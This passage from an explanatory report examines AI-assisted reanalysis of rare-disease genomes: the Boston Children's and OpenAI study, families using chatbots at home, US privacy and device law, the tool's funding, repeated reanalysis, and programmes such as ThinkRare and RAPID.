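The case for data sharing is perhaps the least obvious. When a laboratory finds a disease-causing variant, it can add the variant to ClinVar, where it may help solve another family's case. A mother who finds the same variant with a chatbot will probably tell only her doctor, if anyone. Sharing would be especially useful for an unproven idea such as the link between *S1PR1* and vitiligo, because it could identify a second patient.

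At the moment, that mother depends on whether her child's doctor is willing to look at her finding. With an accredited interpretation service, she could take it to qualified people who would grade the variant, and a certified laboratory would check that the child has it. The editorial's proposals would restore some of the safeguards that patients lose when they work alone.

### Patients who already use AI this way

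Some patients have already started doing this, so the prediction that patients will do it doesn't depend much on the Boston study. Fidji Simo, who was OpenAI's second-ranking executive until July 2026, told The Wall Street Journal that she had used ChatGPT to analyse the results of her whole-genome sequencing. She has POTS, a disorder of the nervous system, and also used ChatGPT to look for experimental treatments and to think of tests to discuss with her doctor. But she is not a typical patient, because she already had her diagnosis and still advises OpenAI part-time.

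Rachel Hinken, from Long Island, had long wondered why her son Oliver was so small and had been late to walk and talk. Doctors told her that he would catch up. In 2025 she uploaded his photograph to Face2Gene, an app for health professionals that looks for signs of genetic disease in faces. It suggested a type of trichorhinophalangeal syndrome, which can cause bone and joint problems. That gave doctors a reason to order genetic testing, which confirmed the syndrome and showed that Hinken had it too.

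Walton describes patients who used language models in a similar way. One was a software engineer in his late twenties with a rare hormonal disorder. He went through his clinical findings with a model, then asked his endocrinologist several times for genetic testing before the endocrinologist gave in. Another was a mother with no background in medicine or computing, who used a model to work out which gene her child's pediatrician should test. Walton's slides don't give the results of either test, so these cases are evidence that patients act on a model's advice, but not that the advice was right.

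Surveys give a better idea of how common this is. Blease, Jones and colleagues surveyed 115 patients and parents between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*. Of these, 63 (55%) had used generative AI for something related to the disease, and 28 had asked it for possible diagnoses. Eleven said it had contributed to a formal diagnosis, and four of those called the contribution critical. One patient had entered years of laboratory results and doctors' notes into ChatGPT, which named a disease that a specialist later confirmed.

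Only 22 of the 115 respondents had received their diagnosis since 2023. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so hardly anyone else could have used it in their search. If all 11 respondents who said AI contributed to their diagnosis were among those 22, AI played some part in half of the recent diagnoses. That share seems too high to apply to patients in general, because the respondents judged the AI's contribution themselves, they came from the mailing lists of patient organisations, and three-quarters of them had a university degree.

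Blease and colleagues also report that 78% had not discussed AI-generated information with a clinician, but that figure seems to include people who had never used AI. Among the 63 users, about 23 (37%) had discussed it with a clinician, and 14 of those found the clinician supportive. Most users had not, so their doctors may not know where the users' ideas come from.

Seven respondents reported some harm. A parent with unusual knowledge of genetics noticed that a chatbot had misread a frameshift in a genetic report as a different kind of variant, an error most parents would have missed.

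### How much expert input did the study need?

According to the NSGC's summary of the editorial, the AI found diagnoses in 4.8% of cases "with minimal expert input", but OpenAI stresses that experts reviewed every candidate. Both descriptions could be accurate if they refer to different stages of the work.

Nobody needed to guide the model while it worked on a case, so this stage required very little expert help. But the stages before and after it, from preparing the data to checking the candidates, depended on experts.

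The 4.8% yield came from this whole process, so it is misleading to cite it alongside only the small amount of expert work in the middle. The study didn't measure how many patients would have reached the right answer from the model's report alone. A patient could easily have picked the wrong candidate from the list, or trusted a list that didn't include the right answer.

Any number of patients can also copy a good prompt once specialists have written it, but the review has to be done afresh for each patient. The review is therefore the part of the expertise that a family at home is least able to replace.

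OpenAI says the study is "not evidence" that patients, clinicians or customers should use its models to diagnose disease. That is sensible, because the researchers tested a team of specialists who used a model, not patients using it on their own. But OpenAI is less cautious in its marketing. Its customer story about the hospital lists ChatGPT as the product, advertises the rare conditions diagnosed and has a button for contacting the sales team. A hospital manager who reads that page could reasonably conclude that OpenAI wants customers to use its products to help with diagnosis.

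### What data can a family get?

American patients can usually see their test reports soon after the laboratory finishes them, because federal law requires health organisations to release electronic health information immediately, as Briefly's *Lab results confusing?* explains. They also have a right to copies of their records under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main federal law on medical privacy. Under US health department guidance, this right applies to genetic laboratories and includes the full list of variants that a test detected. A laboratory normally has 30 days to respond, can extend this once by another 30, and may charge only a reasonable fee based on its costs.

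Parents can generally request a young child's data, and each parent can request their own if the laboratory sequenced them too. The right applies only to laboratories that HIPAA covers, which excludes some research laboratories, so a family whose only sequencing took place in a research project may be unable to get the data.

If the parents of the ten-year-old girl with muscle weakness and foot drop asked for her file, it would typically list where her DNA differs from the reference sequence and how good the signal was. It may not include how common each variant is, what it does to the protein or how laboratories have graded it. The table given to the Boston model included all of this. Her parents would have to add this information and remove the harmless variants before a chatbot could make much use of the file.

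| What the work requires | In the Boston study | For a family with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the patient | Standard codes, sometimes with clinicians' notes | The family's own account and any records they have |
| Variant table | Filtered, with rarity, effects and ClinVar grades | A raw file, or only the laboratory's report |
| Parents' DNA | Available in most cases | Available only if a laboratory has sequenced them |
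| Instructions to the model | A prompt that specialists refined on solved cases | Whatever the family writes or copies |
| Checking the candidates | At least two reviewers | The family, unless a professional agrees to help |
| Confirming the variant | A certified laboratory | Nobody, unless a doctor orders a test |
| Explaining the result | The clinical team | The chatbot |

Preparing the file may not stay difficult, because an AI agent that can run programs could add the missing information and filter the variants itself. However, the girl's parents would have trouble telling whether it had done this correctly, and they would not know if it had removed the wrong variant.

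The family does have one advantage, because the Boston model usually received codes, which lose detail. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Exploring Applications of AI in Genomics and Precision Health* (2026), the researcher Melissa Haendel showed how software can turn a doctor's entry of "mesocardia", an unusual position of the heart, into the much vaguer "congenital heart disease" when converting it to another coding system. A mother can tell the chatbot exactly when her daughter began to trip and what happened next, which could help it distinguish diseases that have the same codes but develop differently.

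### What the law does and doesn't protect

Riconda (2026), a genetic counselor, warns that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, may not apply when people enter their own health or genetic information into a public AI tool. The company's policy then largely determines what happens to the data, so Riconda advises patients to check whether the tool stores what they upload, uses it for training and lets them delete it. An upload can also reveal information about relatives who never agreed to share it.

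Another federal law, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, bars health insurers and employers from some kinds of genetic discrimination. It doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, a gap that could matter a lot to someone who learns about a progressive disease from a chatbot.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. The Boston workflow gives specialists its evidence, so it fits that condition better than a program that returns only a score, but the law also sets other conditions. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify for the exemption, and the FDA kept that limit when it loosened its guidance on advisory software in January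 2026.

General chatbots mostly avoid these rules because their makers say they are intended for other uses. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can connect to a user's medical records. Future Medicine's *Putting the “GP” in “ChatGPT”* (2026) reports that the company warned against using it for diagnosis. Anthropic's Claude can also connect to health records. According to Health Law Advisor's *Health Care Without the Hospital*, both companies state that their products are not intended for diagnosis or treatment and disclaim liability for the accuracy of the health information the products provide.

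The same concern probably explains why OpenAI says that its account of the study does not "describe or endorse an intended customer use" for diagnosis. Device regulation depends on a product's "intended use". By contrast, the FDA has cleared a tool developed by the Mayo Clinic that looks for a rare heart disease in electrocardiograms. A patient who gives a chatbot a genome is using a product that the FDA has not reviewed for that purpose, however well it performs.

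NSGC Perspectives reports that state laws passed in 2026 require human oversight of important clinical and insurance decisions, and that some add safeguards for chatbots. These laws may make hospitals and companies more careful, but they can't do much about a parent who uploads a file at home.

### Is it worth trying?

Suppose 1,000 families with unsolved cases try this at home and the model does as well as it did in Boston. Even if a specialist reviewed and confirmed every correct lead, about 48 families would get a diagnosis, and some of those diagnoses would already be in another hospital's records. The other roughly 950 families would have no confirmed answer, but many would have a plausible list of genes. Some would ask a geneticist to check the list, which would add work for clinics that already have long waiting lists.

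Some families could have better odds of a diagnosis than those in the study, because most patients have not had years of attention from a centre like the Manton Center. A child whose only test was an exome five years ago may have a diagnosis that is easy to find now. But ordinary reanalysis would often find it too, with checks that a chatbot lacks.

It therefore makes sense for a family to ask for reanalysis first. The ACMG recommends considering it every one to two years for exomes, according to *Easing the Reanalysis Burden*, an article by a testing company in NSGC Perspectives. Reanalysis seldom happens unprompted, so asking can make a difference. Families can also refer themselves to the Manton Center. Catherine Brownstein said at the OpenAI event that this is still the only way to get a secure version of the workflow, though the team is working on a tool that others can use.

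A blog post from the BMJ points out that offering reanalysis only on request favours people who know it exists. Chatbots could narrow this gap by telling more families what to ask for, but they may work less well for some families. One study in the NSGC's digest tested models on descriptions of 40 genetic disorders translated into dozens of languages and found that accuracy varied substantially with the language.

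For a family that has already asked for reanalysis without success, a chatbot is a reasonable source of leads and questions. Asking about a named gene or variant is safer than uploading a whole genome with the child's name attached. If the chatbot suggests a cause, the family can take the exact variant and the papers it cites to a geneticist or genetic counselor, and tell them the idea came from AI. The family shouldn't change a child's medicine or make a decision about a pregnancy based on the suggestion until a certified laboratory has confirmed the variant and a specialist agrees that it explains the illness.

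## What would it take to use this in routine care?

Most geneticists have little time to check a family's chatbot suggestion. The Manton Center is building a tool for people in that position. OpenAI calls it a "platform-agnostic, low-cost genetics AI copilot", meaning it should work with any company's model. Catherine Brownstein said at the OpenAI event that patients shouldn't have to reach a major medical center to have every variant evaluated properly. She wants the tool to be for everyone, but the user she described is a clinician or researcher who can already analyze a genome and has no time to start again after a negative test. A pediatrician without that training would still need someone to review the candidates.

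A small clinic would also need a secure place to run the tool. According to OpenAI's customer story, Boston Children's already has an internal ChatGPT system with its own monitoring, as well as the "co-pilot geneticist" behind the figure of more than 40 diagnoses. It isn't clear whether the planned tool is a version of the co-pilot or a new program.

### Who is paying for the tool?

The money comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026) describes as the nonprofit parent that governs the company. The Foundation and the company are easy to mix up. At the event, Brownstein said the grant came from OpenAI, and the host asked her to confirm that it came from the Foundation. The company itself helped fund the study and gave the earlier NextGenAI grant.

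The Foundation is separate from the company but has a large stake in its success. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, together essentially the whole $167 billion. One genetics tool will hardly affect a company of that size, but the funder would still benefit if hospitals chose OpenAI's models, so it's worth checking later whether the tool really runs equally well on other companies' models.

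OpenAI didn't state the size of the grant when it announced it, and Boston Children's Hospital's news item about the study doesn't mention the grant. The OpenAI Foundation's other grants vary too widely to suggest a figure. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or roughly $200,000 each. In September 2026 it gave $40 million to a single cancer center at the University of North Carolina, as part of the more than $125 million for scientific datasets that *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced. Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year. Its first priorities in the life sciences were Alzheimer's disease, public data, and diseases that kill or disable many people, and a diagnostic tool for rare diseases doesn't clearly fit any of them.

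The tool was still in development in the summer of 2026. In late August, Spichak reported that the team was planning further validation and working with OpenAI to give other researchers and clinicians access.

### How repeated reanalysis would work

The study was a one-off reanalysis, but the researchers would like to keep revisiting each case until the patient has a diagnosis. That can take a very long time. Brownstein remembers a family with the same condition in three generations, whose oldest affected member was 91 when the center found the cause. At the OpenAI event, Alan Beggs imagined AI agents regularly reviewing the center's cases in the background. Suyash Shringarpure would have the system email a researcher only about new findings that it was confident were relevant.

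The center could keep a file on the ten-year-old girl with weakness and foot drop, containing her variant table, her symptoms and the candidates that reviewers have rejected, with their reasons. The center could reopen her case if a journal published a paper linking one of her damaged genes to a disease, a laboratory regraded one of her variants in ClinVar, or her doctor recorded a new symptom. Software would check each update against her file, and nobody would spend time on her case unless it found a match. After a match, the model would read the new evidence and write an argument, and a specialist would see only what had changed.

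The matching step doesn't need a language model, because Talos already does most of it. At the rate it reached after its first pass, Talos would flag about ten new variants a month across 2,000 undiagnosed families, which one specialist could manage.

Running the whole Boston workflow again every month would be very different. At two to six candidates per case, 2,000 cases would produce 4,000 to 12,000 candidates each time, and reviewers would already have rejected most of them. (The computing is less of a problem. At six to ten minutes per case it comes to about 200 to 330 hours, and many cases can run at once.)

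Hiding any candidate that was on last month's list would remove repeats, but a new candidate could still appear only because the model's answers vary from run to run. This can't happen with Talos, because its rules are fixed. If the model named a new candidate by chance in one case in ten (an invented figure), the 2,000 families would set off 200 needless alerts a month.

One way around this is to reopen a case only in response to a dated event and require the model to cite evidence newer than the last review. But that would have missed the child with the 22q11.2 deletion, because the clue was already in the old data. A center could reasonably combine a cheap monthly check for new evidence with a full rerun perhaps once a year or when a clearly better model comes out.

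Someone also has to act on the alerts. By 2020 the Manton Center's gene discovery group had enrolled over 2,000 families from all 50 states and 53 countries. Finding a family's current phone number or getting a fresh sample to a certified laboratory may take longer than reading the new paper.

### How many of the 2,000 families could get an answer?

Roughly 2,000 of the center's 5,000 enrolled families are undiagnosed, and Beggs expects AI to point to the cause for "a good number" of them. Applying the study's 4.8% yield to those 2,000 gives about 96 families, but this is not a sound forecast.

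The biggest problem with this estimate is that it depends on the mix of diseases, and the center hasn't published a breakdown of its undiagnosed families. The same calculation would give 200 diagnoses if all 2,000 families resembled the study's neurodevelopmental group, but 20 if they all resembled the sudden-death group. It's also unclear how the team chose the 376 cases. Most of them included data from both parents, and families with less complete data would probably get fewer diagnoses.

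Some of the 2,000 families were already in the study. If they include all 358 of the study's cases without a confirmed diagnosis, 1,642 families remain, and a 4.8% success rate would yield 79 diagnoses. The estimate falls to about 48 if it counts only diagnoses that no other institution had made (11 of 376). Repeated runs, newer knowledge and better models could all raise it. The estimate can't be much more precise than a few dozen to a couple of hundred diagnoses.

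### What has to be in place first

OpenAI wants prospective studies at several hospitals, in which researchers settle their methods first and then record events as they happen. These studies would measure yield, cost, the time it takes to reach a candidate, and effects on care. OpenAI also wants them to record reviewers' effort and the burden of false leads, which the Boston team didn't measure and which are hard to reconstruct afterwards.

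A study of routine use needs to include several hospitals because the published results come from a team that included the workflow's designers, who knew which mistakes to expect from the model. A hospital with thinner records and one part-time geneticist might get more false leads and miss more good ones. The study could also test existing software for comparison, to isolate the model's contribution.

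Researchers should decide which outcomes will count before they start, as the Boston team did with its definition of a diagnosis. If the system will reanalyze cases repeatedly, they also need to set the length of follow-up in advance. A system that runs every month has 12 chances a year to find the answer or raise a false alarm, so a study could make it look good by stopping after a lucky month.

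OpenAI also lists safeguards for the software, including versioned prompts, which means saving the exact wording of the instructions each time someone changes them. If a clinic rewrites the prompt's warning about read depth in March and false leads increase in April, staff need to know which wording produced which report.

A clinic also has to keep track of the model version, and has less control over it. The company that runs a model can change or withdraw it, and a prompt that specialists tuned to one model's mistakes may work poorly with the next. If OpenAI withdraws o3 Deep Research, nobody outside the company will be able to repeat the Boston study exactly.

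A tool that works with any vendor's model makes it easier to switch, but the clinic still has to check whether the replacement is as good. It could keep a set of solved cases and test every new model on them before using it for patients. The clinic would need to replace these cases regularly, because a newer model may have learned the answers from published case reports. Alternatively, it could run a downloadable model on the hospital's own computers, where nobody else can change it, but that model will fall behind newer ones.

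Checking references guards against citations to papers that don't exist or don't support the claim. Software can confirm that a paper exists, but a person still has to read it to see whether it supports the claim. These checks matter even more in periodic reanalysis, where a single new paper may be the only reason to reopen a case.

An audit log would record what data the model received, which model and prompt the clinic used, which papers the model opened, and who made each decision. If a laboratory downgraded a variant from likely pathogenic to uncertain three years after a diagnosis, the clinic could use the log to find every family it had told that this variant was the cause. The log would also preserve the search results, which even an unchanged model might not find again because the web will have changed. It would contain sensitive data and need the same protection as the patient's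 record.

Calibrated uncertainty, the last item on OpenAI's list, matters for Shringarpure's email alerts because an alert needs a score threshold, and the study's uncalibrated scores can't be used to set one. The team would have to compare scores with outcomes in unsolved cases and repeat the comparison for each new model. Wider clinical use would also have to comply with local regulation.

### What could newer models add?

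OpenAI's deep research tool was nearly two years old by December 2026. The company says its newer general models can search and combine more of the literature. It has also built GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences whose uses include working out how a variant affects a protein's structure and function. The Boston study tested neither, and OpenAI says both need separate evaluation.

GPT-Rosalind might be most useful for investigating what a variant does. In the vitiligo case, it could help predict whether the deletion makes the receptor's signal weaker or stronger. For Kyra's frameshift in *HSPB8*, it might help researchers judge whether the altered protein is toxic. These predictions could help a laboratory decide which experiment to do first, but they wouldn't settle either question.

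Shringarpure hopes that models will eventually take a patient's full medical record, including scans and laboratory tests, along with the entire genome file. This would eliminate much of the preparation and avoid the risk that a filter removes the responsible variant. But the team hasn't benchmarked this approach, and the entire genome file would add many more irrelevant variants, making the responsible one harder for the model to find. A full medical record is also much harder to de-identify than a list of codes.

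It would make sense to try a newer model on the 358 cases. If it finds more diagnoses, that could be because the model is better or because new papers have been published since the first run. Rerunning o3 Deep Research at the same time, if it is still available, would help separate the two explanations.

### Finding patients who have never had a genetic test

Reanalysis can't help a child whose DNA nobody has sequenced. Beggs thinks everyone with an undiagnosed condition should have their genome sequenced. He said the test costs less than $1,000, a fraction of the price of a typical MRI scan, but that insurers have been slow to pay for it.

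Many children don't get that far because no doctor suspects a genetic disease. ThinkRare, the program at the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario, looks for them by checking the health records of several hundred thousand children who visit the hospital's clinics against criteria that experts chose. It flags a few who may need to see a rare-disease specialist, but it doesn't predict which disease a child has. Ivan Terekhov, who directs research informatics and AI at the hospital's research institute, told Spichak that the program is for patients who are "bouncing around" and "lost in the system".

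ThinkRare has led to 21 new diagnoses, with a success rate of 70%. Spichak doesn't define the rate, but if it is the share of tested children who got a diagnosis, about 30 children had the test. The rate isn't comparable with the 4.8% in Boston, because ThinkRare picks out children whose records suggest a rare disease and who haven't had the obvious test, while the Boston team worked on cases that the obvious tests had failed to solve. If about 30 children in Ontario did have the test, the nine or so without a diagnosis would be candidates for later reanalysis.

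One child the program flagged, Antony, learned at age ten that he had Chung-Jansen syndrome, an extremely rare genetic condition. Tests showed his brothers and mother had it too. For this family, the biggest benefit was access to help at school that they couldn't get before.

ThinkRare can't yet use doctors' free-text notes. The next version will include language models that read them, which should help it flag more children. The developers are also working on bringing it to other hospitals, but using it across Canada would require regulatory approval.

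A US federal programme called RAPID is trying to build the data and tests that such tools need. ARPA-H, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, will spend up to $98.5 million on it over four and a half years. The University of North Carolina leads a team that will combine clinical, genomic and patient-reported data on thousands of rare diseases. The nonprofit Sage Bionetworks will build a secure platform for developing and comparing AI models. Two companies, FDNA and Probably Genetic, will collect photographs, videos and other data from patients and develop tools that patients can use directly.

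The part most relevant to the Boston workflow is Rare Challenges, a series of competitions that will measure how well AI systems diagnose rare diseases, among other tasks. Researchers outside the four teams can enter. If the organisers use recent cases and keep the answers private, they could compare o3's successors with programs such as Exomiser and Talos on the same patients, with much less risk that the answers were in a model's training data. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon Web Services have promised the programme computing credits, expertise and engineering help, so some of these companies may also have models in the competitions.
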